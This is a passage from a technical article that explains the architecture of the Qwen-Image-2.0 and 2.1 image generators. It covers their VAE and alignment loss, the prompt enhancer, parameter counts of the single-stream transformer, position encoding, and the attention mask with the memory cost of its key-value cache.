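One of them is a set of shortcuts in the network. Each time the encoder shrinks an image, it can blur fine detail. A shortcut stacks the numbers from a block of cells, such as 2 × 2, into the channels of one larger cell. This rearrangement loses nothing and needs no learned weights, so the encoder's learned layers only need to learn a correction to the rearranged numbers. For 2.0 the team used a residual autoencoder with shortcuts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues later tested a longer shortcut, from the pixels directly to the latent, and found that it sped up training.

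Another is the semantic alignment loss, a penalty that pushes the latent to reflect what is in the image as well as its colours. Zhang and colleagues took DINOv2, an existing vision network that produces a vector for each region of a picture, and compared its vectors with those of their latent. If $z'_p$ is the latent at position $p$, converted to the right width, and $f_p$ is DINOv2's vector there, the main part of the penalty is

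$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \max\big(0,\; 1-\cos(z'_p, f_p)-m\big)$$

where $N$ is here the number of positions. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The margin $m$ sets how much disagreement goes unpunished. If the cosine is 0.7, a margin of 0.1 leaves a penalty of 0.2, while a margin of 0.3 leaves none. A second term does the same for pairs of positions, so that two regions that are alike for DINOv2 are also alike in the latent.

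For 2.0, the team applied the alignment strongly at the start of training, to organise the latent in a way that a generator can learn. They then relaxed it so that the VAE could recover fine detail that DINOv2 ignores. Alignment may also partly make up for the loss of Qwen3-VL's picture vectors, which 2.0 discards, because an aligned latent already contains some information about what each region shows.

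The Qwen team also left out the adversarial loss used to train many VAEs, having found it largely redundant at the scale of its training. This loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones. It sharpens textures but can make training unstable, because the two networks keep adapting to each other. The team kept a penalty for differences in pixels, a perceptual penalty based on how another network represents the original and decoded images, and the alignment.

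### What happens to small lettering

A reconstruction test runs an image through the encoder and straight back through the decoder, with no generator involved. The usual score, PSNR or peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and the result. With colour values from 0 to 255, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels. Each 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. The team tested its VAEs on ImageNet and on its own collection of text-rich images, all at 256×256:

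| VAE taken from | Setting | PSNR on ImageNet | PSNR on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image | f8c16 | 33.42 | 36.63 |
| FLUX.1-dev | f8c16 | 32.84 | 32.65 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | f16c32 | 31.08 | 29.23 |
| Wan2.2 | f16c48 | 31.30 | 28.19 |
| Stepvideo-T2V | f16c64 | 31.54 | 29.62 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | f16c64 | 33.42 | 32.81 |

On photographs, the VAE in 2.0 exactly matches the one in the first Qwen-Image, but it is a much larger network. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the older VAE was also built for video, and for still images it uses only 19 million parameters in the encoder and 25 million in the decoder. The decoder in 2.0 has about ten times as many.

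On text, 2.0 has the best score of the VAEs with 16-fold reduction, but it is 3.82 decibels below its predecessor, which means about 2.4 times the squared error. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, a typical error grows from roughly 3.8 to 5.8. Neither would be visible if it were spread evenly over the page, but most of the error falls on the edges of the strokes because the white background is easy to reproduce. If those edges made up a tenth of the pixels and had all of the error, the typical error there would be about 18, compared with 12 for the predecessor. Large letters would look a little softer. In very small ones, where a stroke is a pixel or two wide, the gap in an "e" could start to fill in.

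PSNR can't show whether that makes a letter unreadable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, "orange" turning into "orango" lowers PSNR by less than half a decibel. They therefore built OmniDoc-TokenBench, a test of about 3,000 pieces of real documents, and ran text-recognition software on each image before and after reconstruction. The score is the share of characters that still match, averaged over the images. The first Qwen-Image's VAE scored 0.907, and the finished f16c64 version of the new VAE scored 0.924. The new VAE also had a higher PSNR, 26.00 against 24.94.

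The newer design did worse on one collection of text and better on another. This may be partly because the VAE in 2.0 is a different variant from the one in the second test. The first collection also comes from the original Qwen-Image project, and the team may have tuned the older VAE on similar material. The 3.82-decibel difference suggests that the variant in 2.0 probably lost some sharpness in fine print, but I wouldn't conclude from it that 16-fold reduction is bad for text in general.

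Characters in OmniDoc-TokenBench are about 16 pixels high in Chinese and 10 in English. At 16-fold reduction, a whole Chinese character has to fit into roughly one cell. On a 2048-pixel poster, text of that size would be the small print, and a headline would be many times larger. Native 2K output also helps, because letters would be half as high on the same poster at 1024 pixels.

The problem matters more for editing than for generation. If a user uploads a scanned form and asks for a different logo, all the text on the form passes through the VAE, including the parts the user wanted to keep. Each further edit sends the image through the VAE again, and the errors can add up. A program could avoid this by pasting the untouched areas back from the original.

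### Which VAE 2.1 uses

Neither TechNode nor Unsloth identifies the VAE in 2.1. It could be the one from 2.0, one of the finished versions that Zhang and colleagues describe, or something newer. An unchanged copy from 2.0 seems unlikely, because 2.1 can produce transparent images, which need a fourth number for each pixel, while the VAEs in Zhang and colleagues' paper take only three. Qwen could have adapted the old VAE by widening its first and last layers and training it a little further.

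The difference matters for small text. With 128 channels instead of 64, the finished VAE scored 0.962 on OmniDoc-TokenBench, the highest of the VAEs compared. If 2.1 uses that version, it may not have 2.0's loss of sharpness, so the reconstruction scores for 2.0 may not apply to 2.1.

### The prompt enhancer

Even a good encoder can't supply details that the user left out. The prompt "a poster for a jazz night" doesn't specify the layout, colours or wording, so the generator has to determine them during denoising. The optional 9-billion-parameter prompt enhancer that the Qwen team trained for 2.0 adds these details to the prompt before generation.

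Training the prompt enhancer required pairs of short and detailed prompts. To make them, the team started with detailed descriptions of images, sorted them into four types (general, portrait, text and complex text), and had a program make them worse, for example by removing the lighting or the background, or by rewriting the description in casual language. A paragraph about a tabby cat asleep on a green velvet armchair in grey morning light could end up as "cat sleeping on a chair". Because the program recorded each thing it removed, the team could reverse the record into a chain of reasoning that leads from the short prompt to the detailed one. The team trained the enhancer on the short prompt, the reasoning and the detailed description.

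This teaches the enhancer to write plausible descriptions, but these may not produce good pictures. In a second phase, the enhancer therefore wrote several versions of each prompt, and an image generator with fixed weights made pictures from them. A multimodal language model scored the pictures for consistency and looks, and simple rules checked the wording. Training then made the enhancer more likely to rewrite prompts in the ways that scored better.

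For editing, the team instead trained the enhancer on concise prompts, because the input picture already contains most of the detail and an embellished instruction could lead to changes the user never asked for.

Some of the team's examples depend more on knowledge or reasoning than on style. One prompt asks for an ink painting that includes the complete classical poem "Yellow Crane Tower", but doesn't supply the text. Another asks for a 4×4 sudoku with three empty cells. A language model can recall the poem or work out a valid grid and write every character into the prompt, so the generator only has to draw them. The team reports that the enhancer consistently improved quality, prompt following and reasoning, and illustrates this with selected pairs of pictures. These pairs show what the enhancer can do, but not how often it helps or adds something unwelcome.

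There is no sign that 2.1 comes with an enhancer. Unsloth's download page lists only the VAE and the Qwen3-VL encoder as needed alongside the generator file, so 2.1 can run without one. The page's headings cover generation, editing, transparency and memory, but not prompt rewriting. Qwen could still offer an enhancer separately or run one on its own servers. People who use 2.1 at home can get a similar effect by asking any capable chatbot to expand their prompt, though the chatbot won't have had the second phase of training, in which the enhancer learned from the pictures its prompts produced.

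## The 32-layer single-stream transformer

The generator processes the vectors from Qwen3-VL and the latent cells together in a stack of layers that all have the same structure. *Chimera Learns to Draw*, an article from the chip company Quadric on Design & Reuse, reports that the generator in 2.1 has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers inside the stack. Quadric rewrote the network for its own chips, and when it gave its version of a layer the official model's inputs, the outputs matched the official ones with a cosine similarity of 0.99999999. A copy with the wrong width couldn't match this closely, and Cornelißen also gives 32 layers.

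The layers are single-stream, meaning text and image tokens pass through the same weights. The first Qwen-Image had dual-stream layers, with separate weights for text and images. Sharing the weights accounts for at least half of the drop from 20 billion parameters to 7 billion.

### One layer from input to output

The steps below follow Qwen's description of a layer in 2.0. Before the first layer, the program converts the text vectors and image tokens to the same width and joins them into one sequence. For the prompt "a red bicycle against a white wall", the sequence might be ten text tokens followed by several thousand image tokens. Each layer then does the following.

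1. It normalises every token's vector, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. It multiplies the vector by a factor that depends on $t$, the current noise level. This is called modulation.
3. It multiplies the vector by three large tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value, and cuts each of these into shorter pieces called heads.
4. It normalises the queries and keys again and rotates them by angles that depend on the token's position.
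5. Each head carries out attention separately. A fourth table mixes the results from all the heads. (An attention mask can limit which tokens draw on which others.)
6. It adds the result to the vector that came into the layer.
7. It normalises and modulates the vector once more and sends it through the feed-forward part, which works on each token alone. This part expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the vector back to its old width and adds the result as in step 6.

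Multiple attention heads let a token use several kinds of information at once. For a latent cell on the bicycle's frame, one head might draw on the word "red" while another draws on neighbouring cells to continue the line of the tube. The first Qwen-Image has 24 heads of 128 numbers each, according to Hugging Face. If Qwen-Image-2.1 uses heads of the same size, it has 32.

Because of the additions in steps 6 and 7, each layer only has to compute a correction to its input. After the last layer, the program discards the text tokens, and an output table turns each image token into velocities for the numbers that token covers.

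### Keeping the numbers in range

According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, training on text and images together can make activations, the numbers inside the vectors, excessively large. If one entry in a vector of 4,096 is 1,000 and the others are around 1, normalisation divides every entry by about 16. The ordinary entries shrink to about 0.06, and the information they hold about the token is nearly lost. Large activations can also saturate a neuron, so that its output barely changes with its input and training gets hardly any signal about how to adjust it.

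Qwen-Image-2.0 has three features meant to keep training stable: its modulation, its feed-forward part, and the normalisation of queries and keys. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4* lists the first two as changes to the transformer. The normalisation was already part of the first Qwen-Image.

That normalisation uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its $d$ entries:

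$$\hat{q} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

Without it, attention can become all-or-nothing. If a token's scores for two others are 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. If the queries and keys then grow tenfold during training, the scores become 200 and 100, and the first token takes practically everything. With RMSNorm and 128 entries, every query and key has a length of $\sqrt{128}$, however large it was before. The dot product of two such vectors is at most 128, and attention divides it by $\sqrt{128}$, so no score can go beyond about 11.3 in either direction. (RMSNorm usually also has a learned factor for each entry, which can stretch this limit.)

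Modulation tells the layers how much noise is left, because the same weights have to handle every denoising step. The usual form has a factor and an offset, both computed from $t$:

$$h' = \alpha h + \beta$$

Qwen-Image-2.0 drops the offset and keeps $h' = \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.3$, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.9 under the old rule and 0.6 under the new one. An entry of 0 becomes 0.3 under the old rule and stays 0 under the new one. The noise level can therefore strengthen or weaken a token's existing signal, but it can no longer add the same constant to every token. Computing $\alpha$ alone also requires fewer weights.

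The feed-forward part uses SwiGLU, in which one half of the computation controls how much of the other half gets through:

$$h = \Phi_1(x) \otimes \sigma(\Phi_2(x)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are two tables of weights, and $\otimes$ multiplies the results entry by entry. Suppose one entry of $\Phi_1(x)$ is 3. If the same entry of $\Phi_2(x)$ is 4, $\sigma$ turns it into 3.93 and the product is 11.8. If it is −4, $\sigma$ turns it into −0.07 and the product is −0.2, so the gate is almost shut. A third table then returns the vector to its normal width.

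The team says it introduced SwiGLU to reduce the large activations, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. SwiGLU multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input, so when the gate is wide open, doubling $x$ makes the output about four times as large, while the output of an ordinary feed-forward layer would only double. The normalisation before this step limits $x$, and a closed gate can block a large value, so the team may well be right in practice. The architecture section of the report doesn't give measurements of activations with and without SwiGLU, or a similar comparison for the modulation.

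### Positions for words and image cells

Attention by itself ignores order. If the program shuffled the latent cells, each would receive the same information as before, so the network needs some other way to know where a cell is. Qwen's image models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It treats a query or key as a series of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

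$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot(R_{n-m}\,k)$$

so the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. A head that has learned to look two cells to the left can do so anywhere in the picture.

A cell has a row and a column, though, while a word has only its place in a sentence. Qwen's answer in the first Qwen-Image was MSRoPE, short for Multimodal Scalable RoPE, and 2.0 uses it too. It numbers the rows and columns of the image from the centre and places the words along the diagonal beyond the bottom right corner. For a latent of 4 by 4 cells and the prompt "red bicycle", taking each word as one token, the positions are:

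| Row / column | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | cell | cell | cell | cell | | |
| **−1** | cell | cell | cell | cell | | |
| **0** | cell | cell | cell | cell | | |
| **1** | cell | cell | cell | cell | | |
| **2** | | | | | red | |
| **3** | | | | | | bicycle |

"Red" is at (2, 2) and "bicycle" at (3, 3). They are one step apart on both axes, so MSRoPE works like a language model's one-dimensional RoPE for the words. No word shares a row or column with any cell. If the prompt ran along an extra row under the picture, "red" would line up with one column of cells, and the network would have to learn to ignore the alignment.

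Numbering from the centre helps when the resolution changes. In a latent of 8 by 8 cells, the rows run from −4 to 3, and the middle 16 cells keep the numbers they had in the smaller 4-by-4 grid. Only the positions around the edges are new to a network trained on small pictures. This suited the training of 2.0, which started at 256 pixels and went up to 2,048. The words' positions do change, since they now start at (4, 4).

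According to Hugging Face, the first Qwen-Image splits each attention head's 128 numbers into groups of 16, 56 and 56. The two groups of 56 encode the row and the column. The group of 16 encodes a third coordinate, which the editing model uses to distinguish the input picture from the output. Without it, the top left cells of the two pictures would have the same position.

### Which of these choices 2.1 keeps

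There is less evidence for 2.1. The Design & Reuse article confirms that text and image tokens attend to each other in every layer and that the noise level modulates every layer. It also says Quadric's chips had to handle rotary tables and adaptive normalisation, so the model uses some form of RoPE. The article doesn't give the modulation formula or the position layout, and it doesn't mention SwiGLU or normalised queries and keys.

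I expect Qwen kept most of the 2.0 design choices that made training more stable, since it published that design only four months before releasing 2.1 and had no obvious reason to reverse them. But 2.1-Turbo uses a newly named pipeline, QwenImage21Pipeline, so programmers can't assume that code for the older models will work with it.

### Counting to 7 billion

The total of 7 billion parameters depends on the number of layers (32), their width (4,096), and how far the feed-forward part expands each vector. Quadric's article doesn't give the last number, but the other figures narrow it down.

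Each layer has four 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrices. Each matrix holds 16.8 million weights, for a total of 67.1 million per layer. Unsloth lists an FP8 copy of the generator at 7.12 gigabytes. Since each weight takes at least one byte, the generator has at most about 7.12 billion weights, or 222 million for each of the 32 layers. That leaves at most about 155 million per layer for everything except attention.

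SwiGLU has three tables. If it expands the vector to 12,288 numbers, three times the width, the tables hold 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 = 151 million weights. The 32 layers then total 6.98 billion weights, which leaves a little of the 7 billion for the input and output tables. Qwen3-8B, the language model inside the condition encoder, has the same width and expansion, so Qwen may have reused its proportions.

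This is an estimate, and other layouts also fit under the limit:

| Possible layer in 2.1 | Weights per layer | Weights in 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, SwiGLU expanding to 12,288 | 218 million | 6.98 billion |
| Full attention, ordinary feed-forward part expanding to 16,384 | 201 million | 6.44 billion |
| Attention with a quarter as many keys and values, SwiGLU expanding to 12,288 | 193 million | 6.17 billion |
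| Full attention, SwiGLU expanding to 12,288, and a full-width modulation table in each layer | 285 million | 9.13 billion |

The last row is too large. If each layer of 2.1 had its own full-width table of weights to compute its modulation, Qwen would have needed an unusually narrow feed-forward part to stay at 7 billion parameters. More likely, the layers share most of this computation or use much smaller tables.

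### Why two streams double a layer

A dual-stream layer uses separate tables of weights for text tokens and image tokens. For example, the word "red" gets its query from one table, and a cell on the bicycle's frame gets its query from another. The layer also has two sets of weights for keys, values, the feed-forward part and the modulation. The two kinds of token interact only in attention, where each token can draw on all the others.

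The first Qwen-Image has 60 such layers, and its 24 heads of 128 numbers make a width of 3,072. A square table of that width has 9.44 million weights. In each stream, attention takes four such tables. The feed-forward part is of the ordinary kind and expands the vector fourfold and shrinks it again, which takes as many weights as eight. The modulation takes six, because it computes a factor, an offset and a gate for attention and the same three for the feed-forward part. (A gate scales a result before the layer adds it.)

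| Part of a layer in the first Qwen-Image | Text stream | Image stream | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.7 million | 37.7 million | 75.5 million |
| Feed-forward part | 75.5 million | 75.5 million | 151.0 million |
| Modulation | 56.6 million | 56.6 million | 113.2 million |
| Total | 169.9 million | 169.9 million | 339.7 million |

Sixty layers of 339.7 million weights make 20.4 billion, which matches the size Qwen gives.

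Stable Diffusion 3 shows the same doubling. *Enhancing Photogrammetric Digital Surface Models with Pretrained Diffusion Models and Multimodal Conditioning* (2026) uses the model to improve height maps made from photographs. This task doesn't need prompts, so the paper removes the text stream, which cuts the transformer from 2 billion parameters to 1 billion. It also removes the text tokens, which a single-stream model still has to process, so the result confirms the difference in parameter count but doesn't test how well shared weights work.

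### Where the other 13 billion went

Qwen-Image-2.1's generator has about 13.4 billion fewer parameters than the first Qwen-Image's. Removing one of the two streams accounts for 10.2 billion of that reduction, or 76%, and would leave a model with 10.2 billion parameters. The remaining 3.2 billion of the reduction must come from other design changes.

The modulation is the most likely of these. In the first Qwen-Image it uses 6.8 billion weights, a third of the total, although it only conveys the noise level to the layers. The image stream alone has 3.4 billion of these weights. If 2.1 computes its modulation with few weights, as the count above suggests, this saving accounts for the whole remainder.

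It also makes the 76% somewhat arbitrary. Either sharing or modulation with fewer weights would, on its own, have removed the text stream's modulation weights, another 3.4 billion. If they are credited to the modulation change, sharing accounts for 6.8 billion, or about half of the drop. Sharing therefore explains between half and three quarters of the drop, depending on how those weights are counted.

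The change of shape removes only about 5% of the weights. Going from 60 layers to 32 nearly halves them, but increasing the width from 3,072 to 4,096 makes each square table 1.78 times as large. SwiGLU, if 2.1 uses it at the size estimated above, adds back slightly more than that 5%.

Qwen-Image-2.1 is smaller than the first Qwen-Image but does about the same amount of work for each image token. In the first model, an image token passes only through the image stream, and the network computes the modulation once per step for all tokens, so each image token uses 6.8 billion weights. In 2.1 it uses at most about 7 billion. The smaller model saves a great deal of memory. Qwen's slogan for 2.0, "smaller model, faster speed", suggests that the smaller size also makes the model fast, but any large gain in speed over the first Qwen-Image has to come from elsewhere, such as fewer tokens or fewer denoising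 steps.

The experiment with Stable Diffusion 3 is consistent with this. With half its weights removed, the model ran only about 1.4 times as fast as the full model in a test that included decoding the images, and part of that gain presumably came from having no text tokens to process.

### What "MMDiT" means

The Qwen team calls the generator in 2.0 an MMDiT, a multimodal diffusion transformer. The name comes from Stable Diffusion 3, whose layers were dual-stream, and many people in the field therefore take it to mean a model with two sets of weights. The first Qwen-Image was an MMDiT in this sense.

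For 2.0, however, the team writes that text and image tokens go through a "shared transformer backbone", and the caption of its architecture diagram refers to a "unified stream" containing both. The second phrase is clearer evidence of a single stream, since a dual-stream model, whose streams meet in attention, could also loosely be said to have a shared backbone. The equations also have only one modulation and one SwiGLU, with no separate versions for text. The Decoder likewise describes a single stream.

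The term MMDiT has evidently broadened, and now often means only that text and image tokens share one attention computation. Hugging Face's *Releases*, the notes on new versions of the Diffusers library, describes the image model Krea 2 as a "single-stream MMDiT", which would be a contradiction under the older meaning. So 2.0 and 2.1 are probably more similar than their labels suggest. It is unclear whether they have the same number of layers, because the architecture section for 2.0 gives neither a layer count nor a width.

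### Z-Image and the price of sharing

Another team at Alibaba had already built a compact single-stream model, Z-Image, which came out in November 2025 with about 6 billion parameters. It has 30 shared layers of width 3,840, with a SwiGLU part that expands each vector to 10,240 numbers. Counted the same way as before, each layer has 177 million weights.

Z-Image also has four extra layers before the shared stack, two that process only the text and two that process only the image. Its 34 layers have 6.0 billion weights. Like 2.0, it has no offset in its modulation. The modulation adds few weights because each layer computes it from a vector of only 256 numbers. Mapping 256 numbers to four sets of 3,840 takes 3.9 million weights, whereas mapping from the full width of 3,840 would take 59 million. If 2.1 does something similar, that would explain how its 32 wide layers fit into 7 billion weights.

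One reason to share weights between text and image tokens is that there are so few text tokens. With 16,384 image tokens, a 50-token prompt makes up 0.3% of the sequence, and even a 1,000-token prompt makes up less than 6%. The first Qwen-Image reserved half of its 20 billion parameters for text tokens, and those parameters repeated some of the condition encoder's work.

However, word vectors and noisy latents are very different, and a shared table has to produce useful queries from both. Improving it for one may make it worse for the other. The large activations that the Qwen team saw in joint training could be a symptom of this, although large models that process only text have them too. Any harm would most likely appear with prompts that depend on exact wording, such as a poster with several lines of text in set places. A single-stream model is also harder to fine-tune selectively, because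 every adjustment affects how the layers process the prompt. With two streams, someone who teaches the model a new visual style can adjust the image weights and leave the text weights alone.

Other designs keep some separate processing for text. Z-Image has its two text layers. Krea 2, according to Hugging Face, combines vectors from twelve layers of its Qwen3-VL encoder in a small text stage before the shared layers. FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs has 19 dual-stream layers followed by 38 single-stream ones. The developers of all three apparently thought that text should have some weights of its own, at least at the beginning.

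Measuring how much quality is lost by sharing weights would require training two generators on the same data, with the same encoder and VAE, one with shared weights and one with separate weights. The result would depend on whether the two models had the same width and depth or the same total size. At the same width and depth, the dual-stream model has about twice the weights and nearly the same computing time, so it would produce better quality and need only more memory. At the same total size, the single-stream model can be wider or deeper, and every image token benefits from the extra weights. Total size matters to a team that wants its model to run on ordinary graphics cards, and by that measure sharing looks like the better use of 7 billion parameters.

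## How the attention mask lets input images be computed once

A single-stream generator does as much computation for each token of an input image as for each token of the new image. A request with ten input images can contain several times as many input tokens as output tokens.

If every token can attend to every other, the generator has to run all the input images through all 32 layers at each of the 40 denoising steps. The images don't change between steps, but their vectors inside the network do, because each input token attends to the output, which has a little less noise at every step. The generator therefore can't reuse the vectors from the previous step.

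Qwen-Image-2.1 uses a design called mixed-granularity attention to avoid the repeated work. Its attention mask stops the input tokens from attending to the output tokens, so the generator computes the keys and values of the instruction and the input images in the first step, stores them, and reuses them in the other 39 steps.

Chatbots use the same kind of store, a KV cache, to avoid reprocessing a conversation for every new word. A chatbot's cache grows with the conversation, but an image model's stays the same size because the program discards the output's keys and values, which are out of date after each step.

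### Which tokens can draw on which

A mask works by changing the attention scores before they become shares. The program adds a number $M_{ij}$ to the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, which becomes

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+M_{ij}$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 if token $i$ may attend to token $j$, which leaves the attention score unchanged. Otherwise, it is minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly 0.

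Suppose a request consists of a system prefix (the fixed text that the program adds), one input image, the user's instruction and the output image, in that order. Each row of the table shows what one kind of token can attend to.

| | System prefix | Input picture | Instruction | Output picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System prefix** | itself and earlier tokens | no | no | no |
| **Input picture** | yes | all of it | no | no |
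| **Instruction** | yes | yes | itself and earlier tokens | no |
| **Output picture** | yes | yes | yes | all of it |

The name "mixed-granularity" refers to the two kinds of rule in this table. For text, the mask works token by token, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. For pictures, it works on whole blocks, so every cell in a picture can draw on every other cell. A token-by-token rule would suit pictures badly because their cells have no natural reading order.

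With 2 prefix tokens, 4 input image cells, 3 instruction tokens and 4 output cells, full attention compares 13 × 13 = 169 pairs in each layer. The mask allows 103 pairs: 3 for the prefix, 24 for the input image, 24 for the instruction and 52 for the output. From the second step on, only the 52 output pairs need to be computed.

Quadric's finding that text and image tokens attend to each other in every layer is compatible with this mask, because the instruction attends to the input image and the output image attends to the instruction. Neither TechNode nor Unsloth describes the mask, and the code may differ from the table in details, such as whether a second input image can attend to the first.

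### Why the stored keys stay correct

Reusing a key gives the right answer only if computing it again would produce the same key. To see when that holds, let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and let $A(i)$ be the set of tokens that $i$ can draw on. The layer's work then has the form

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = F_l\big(h_i^{(l)},\ \{k_j^{(l)}, v_j^{(l)} : j\in A(i)\},\ t\big)$$

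and the keys and values in layer $l$ depend only on the vectors entering that layer and on $t$.

An input token's initial vector comes from the VAE or the condition encoder, so it is the same at every denoising step. After passing through a layer, the vector can differ between steps if $A(i)$ includes an output token, whose own vector differs at each step, or if the layer uses the time step $t$ in its calculation.

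If neither applies to any input token, the first layer outputs the same vectors for the input tokens at every step. The second layer then receives the same vectors each time, so the same argument applies to it and to each later layer, through all 32. The stored keys and values therefore match what recomputing them would give, apart from rounding.

The first condition must hold for every input token. If the first word of the instruction could attend to the output tokens, its keys would change from the second layer on, and the keys of all later words would change from the third layer on.

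The cache is exact as long as no input token attends to the output. The instruction could therefore attend to itself in both directions, and the input image could attend to the instruction, without making the cache inexact. Mixed-granularity attention, which lets words attend only to earlier words, is stricter than reuse between denoising steps requires.

The stricter order makes the input picture's keys the same for every instruction, because the picture comes before the instruction and can't attend to it. A user who tries "make the bicycle blue" and then "make the bicycle green" on the same photograph could use one cache for both. With guidance, the predictions with and without the prompt could also share the pictures' keys, provided that both include the pictures in the same positions.

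### The time step

The mask meets only the first condition. Because modulation depends on the noise level, an input token's keys would change from step to step even if the token attended only to itself.

A model can avoid this by leaving the input tokens unmodulated, or by always modulating them as if $t$ were 0. The second method suits input images because $t=0$ stands for a clean latent and an input image contains no noise. It also adds almost no computation, since it requires only one extra set of factors.

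An older Qwen model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, already did part of this. Its Diffusers code has a setting called `zero_cond_t`, which modulates the input images with $t=0$ and everything else with the current $t$. That model couldn't reuse its input keys exactly, because its input tokens attended to the noisy output. Its text tokens also changed with $t$.

Qwen-Image-2.1 also stores the instruction's keys, so the text would need a fixed time step too. The model most likely uses a fixed value of $t$ for all input tokens, but this is an inference from the reuse, since neither TechNode nor Unsloth covers it. Quadric's observation that the noise level modulates every layer doesn't rule this out, because the output tokens need the current $t$ either way. Someone with the weights could check by computing the input keys at two different time steps and comparing them.

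If the keys turned out to differ, reusing them would be an approximation. The first step would also be a poor time to copy them, because the noise level is then furthest from that of a clean image.

### How much work the cache saves

This example uses illustrative numbers, not measurements of 2.1. It has ten input images of 4,096 tokens each, an output of 16,384 tokens and 40 denoising steps, and it ignores the few text tokens. If each token covers 16×16 pixels, each input is 1024×1024 and the output is 2048×2048.

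| | Recomputing at every step | Caching after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens processed | 1,638,400 | 40,960 |
| Output tokens processed | 655,360 | 655,360 |
| Total tokens processed | 2,293,760 | 696,320 |
| Comparisons per attention layer, all steps | 131.5 billion | 38.5 billion |

Caching reduces the number of processed tokens by a factor of 3.3 and the number of comparisons by 3.4. (The last row assumes that each input picture can draw on itself and on the earlier ones.)

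The general formula for the saving in tokens, with $C$ input tokens, $O$ output tokens and $S$ steps, is

$$\text{saving} = \frac{S\,(C+O)}{C+S\,O}$$

With many steps it approaches $1 + C/O$, so it depends mainly on the size of the inputs relative to the output. The table also includes a four-step run, as a step-distilled model might use.

| Request, with an output of 16,384 tokens | Saving at 40 steps | Saving at 4 steps |
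|---|---|---|
| A text prompt of 50 tokens | 1.003 times | 1.002 times |
| One input picture of 16,384 tokens | 1.95 times | 1.6 times |
| Ten input pictures of 4,096 tokens | 3.3 times | 2.2 times |
| Ten input pictures of 16,384 tokens | 8.8 times | 3.1 times |

The cache barely helps with plain text-to-image generation, because there is so little to store. It helps more with editing, and most when there are several large reference images.

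Keeping the cache for a second instruction saves little further computation at 40 steps. In the example with ten smaller pictures, the first pass over the inputs accounts for 40,960 of the 696,320 tokens, or 6%. At four steps it would account for 38%, so a model that runs in so few steps would gain much more from sharing a cache between requests.

Reference pictures still add computation with the cache, because each output token compares its query with all the stored keys at every step and in every layer. In the example, each token makes 57,344 comparisons per layer, against 16,384 when there are no inputs.

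By a rough count, the request with ten pictures takes 6.8 times as much arithmetic as generating the same output from text alone if the program recomputes everything, and about twice as much if it caches. The count includes one multiplication and one addition per token for each of about 7 billion weights. It also includes about 16,000 operations for comparing two tokens in a layer at a width of 4,096 and adding up the values. The actual difference in waiting time also depends on the hardware and on how well the software handles the mask.

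### Whether it saves memory

One might expect a design that avoids repeated work to save memory too. Compared with recomputing the inputs, caching usually needs more.

For each input token, every layer has to store a key and a value. If both have the full width of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, the cache takes

$$32 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes}$$

or about half a megabyte per token. The 40,960 input tokens in the example then take 21.5 gigabytes. That is more than the generator's own weights, which take about 14 gigabytes in the same format. Ten input pictures of 16,384 tokens would take 86 gigabytes.

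Without a cache, the program can discard each layer's keys and values when that layer finishes, so it needs space for only one layer's keys and values at a time. That takes 0.94 gigabytes for all 57,344 tokens. The widest vectors in the feed-forward part take about 2.8 gigabytes more, if that part expands each vector to 12,288 numbers as estimated earlier. Inputs account for about five sevenths of each figure. Caching can therefore save less than 3 gigabytes of working space, but it adds 21.5 gigabytes of stored keys and values.

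Two details of 2.1 could make the cache much smaller. Some transformers let groups of four heads share their keys and values, which reduces the stored width to a quarter. Tokens that cover 32 by 32 pixels would reduce the number of tokens by the same factor. Both are compatible with the public figures for 2.1, so the cache for ten 1024×1024 pictures could have any of these sizes:

| Stored keys and values | With 16×16-pixel tokens | With 32×32-pixel tokens |
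|---|---|---|
| Full width of 4,096 | 21.5 GB | 5.4 GB |
| A quarter of that width | 5.4 GB | 1.3 GB |

Only the smallest of them would come close to saving memory overall, and larger tokens would also reduce the working space that caching frees.

The first Qwen-Image would need an even larger cache. Modular's version of that model has no KV cache, but with one, its 60 layers would store 737,280 bytes per token, or 30.2 gigabytes for the same 40,960 tokens. Qwen-Image-2.1 has wider layers but enough fewer of them that its cache would be 29% smaller.

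The generator uses one layer at a time, so a program could keep the cache in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card, and fetch each layer's part shortly before it is needed. Over a connection of 25 gigabytes per second, fetching the whole 21.5-gigabyte cache would take about 0.9 seconds per denoising step. A card that does 200 trillion operations per second would need about 3.6 seconds to compute the step, so it could do most of the fetching while it computes.

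Unsloth's published memory estimates can't be used to check which of these sizes is right, because its app runs 2.1 only for text-to-image generation. With no input images, a 50-token prompt needs at most 26 megabytes of cache. Editing with many reference images is therefore likely to need more memory than those estimates suggest.

### What other image models do

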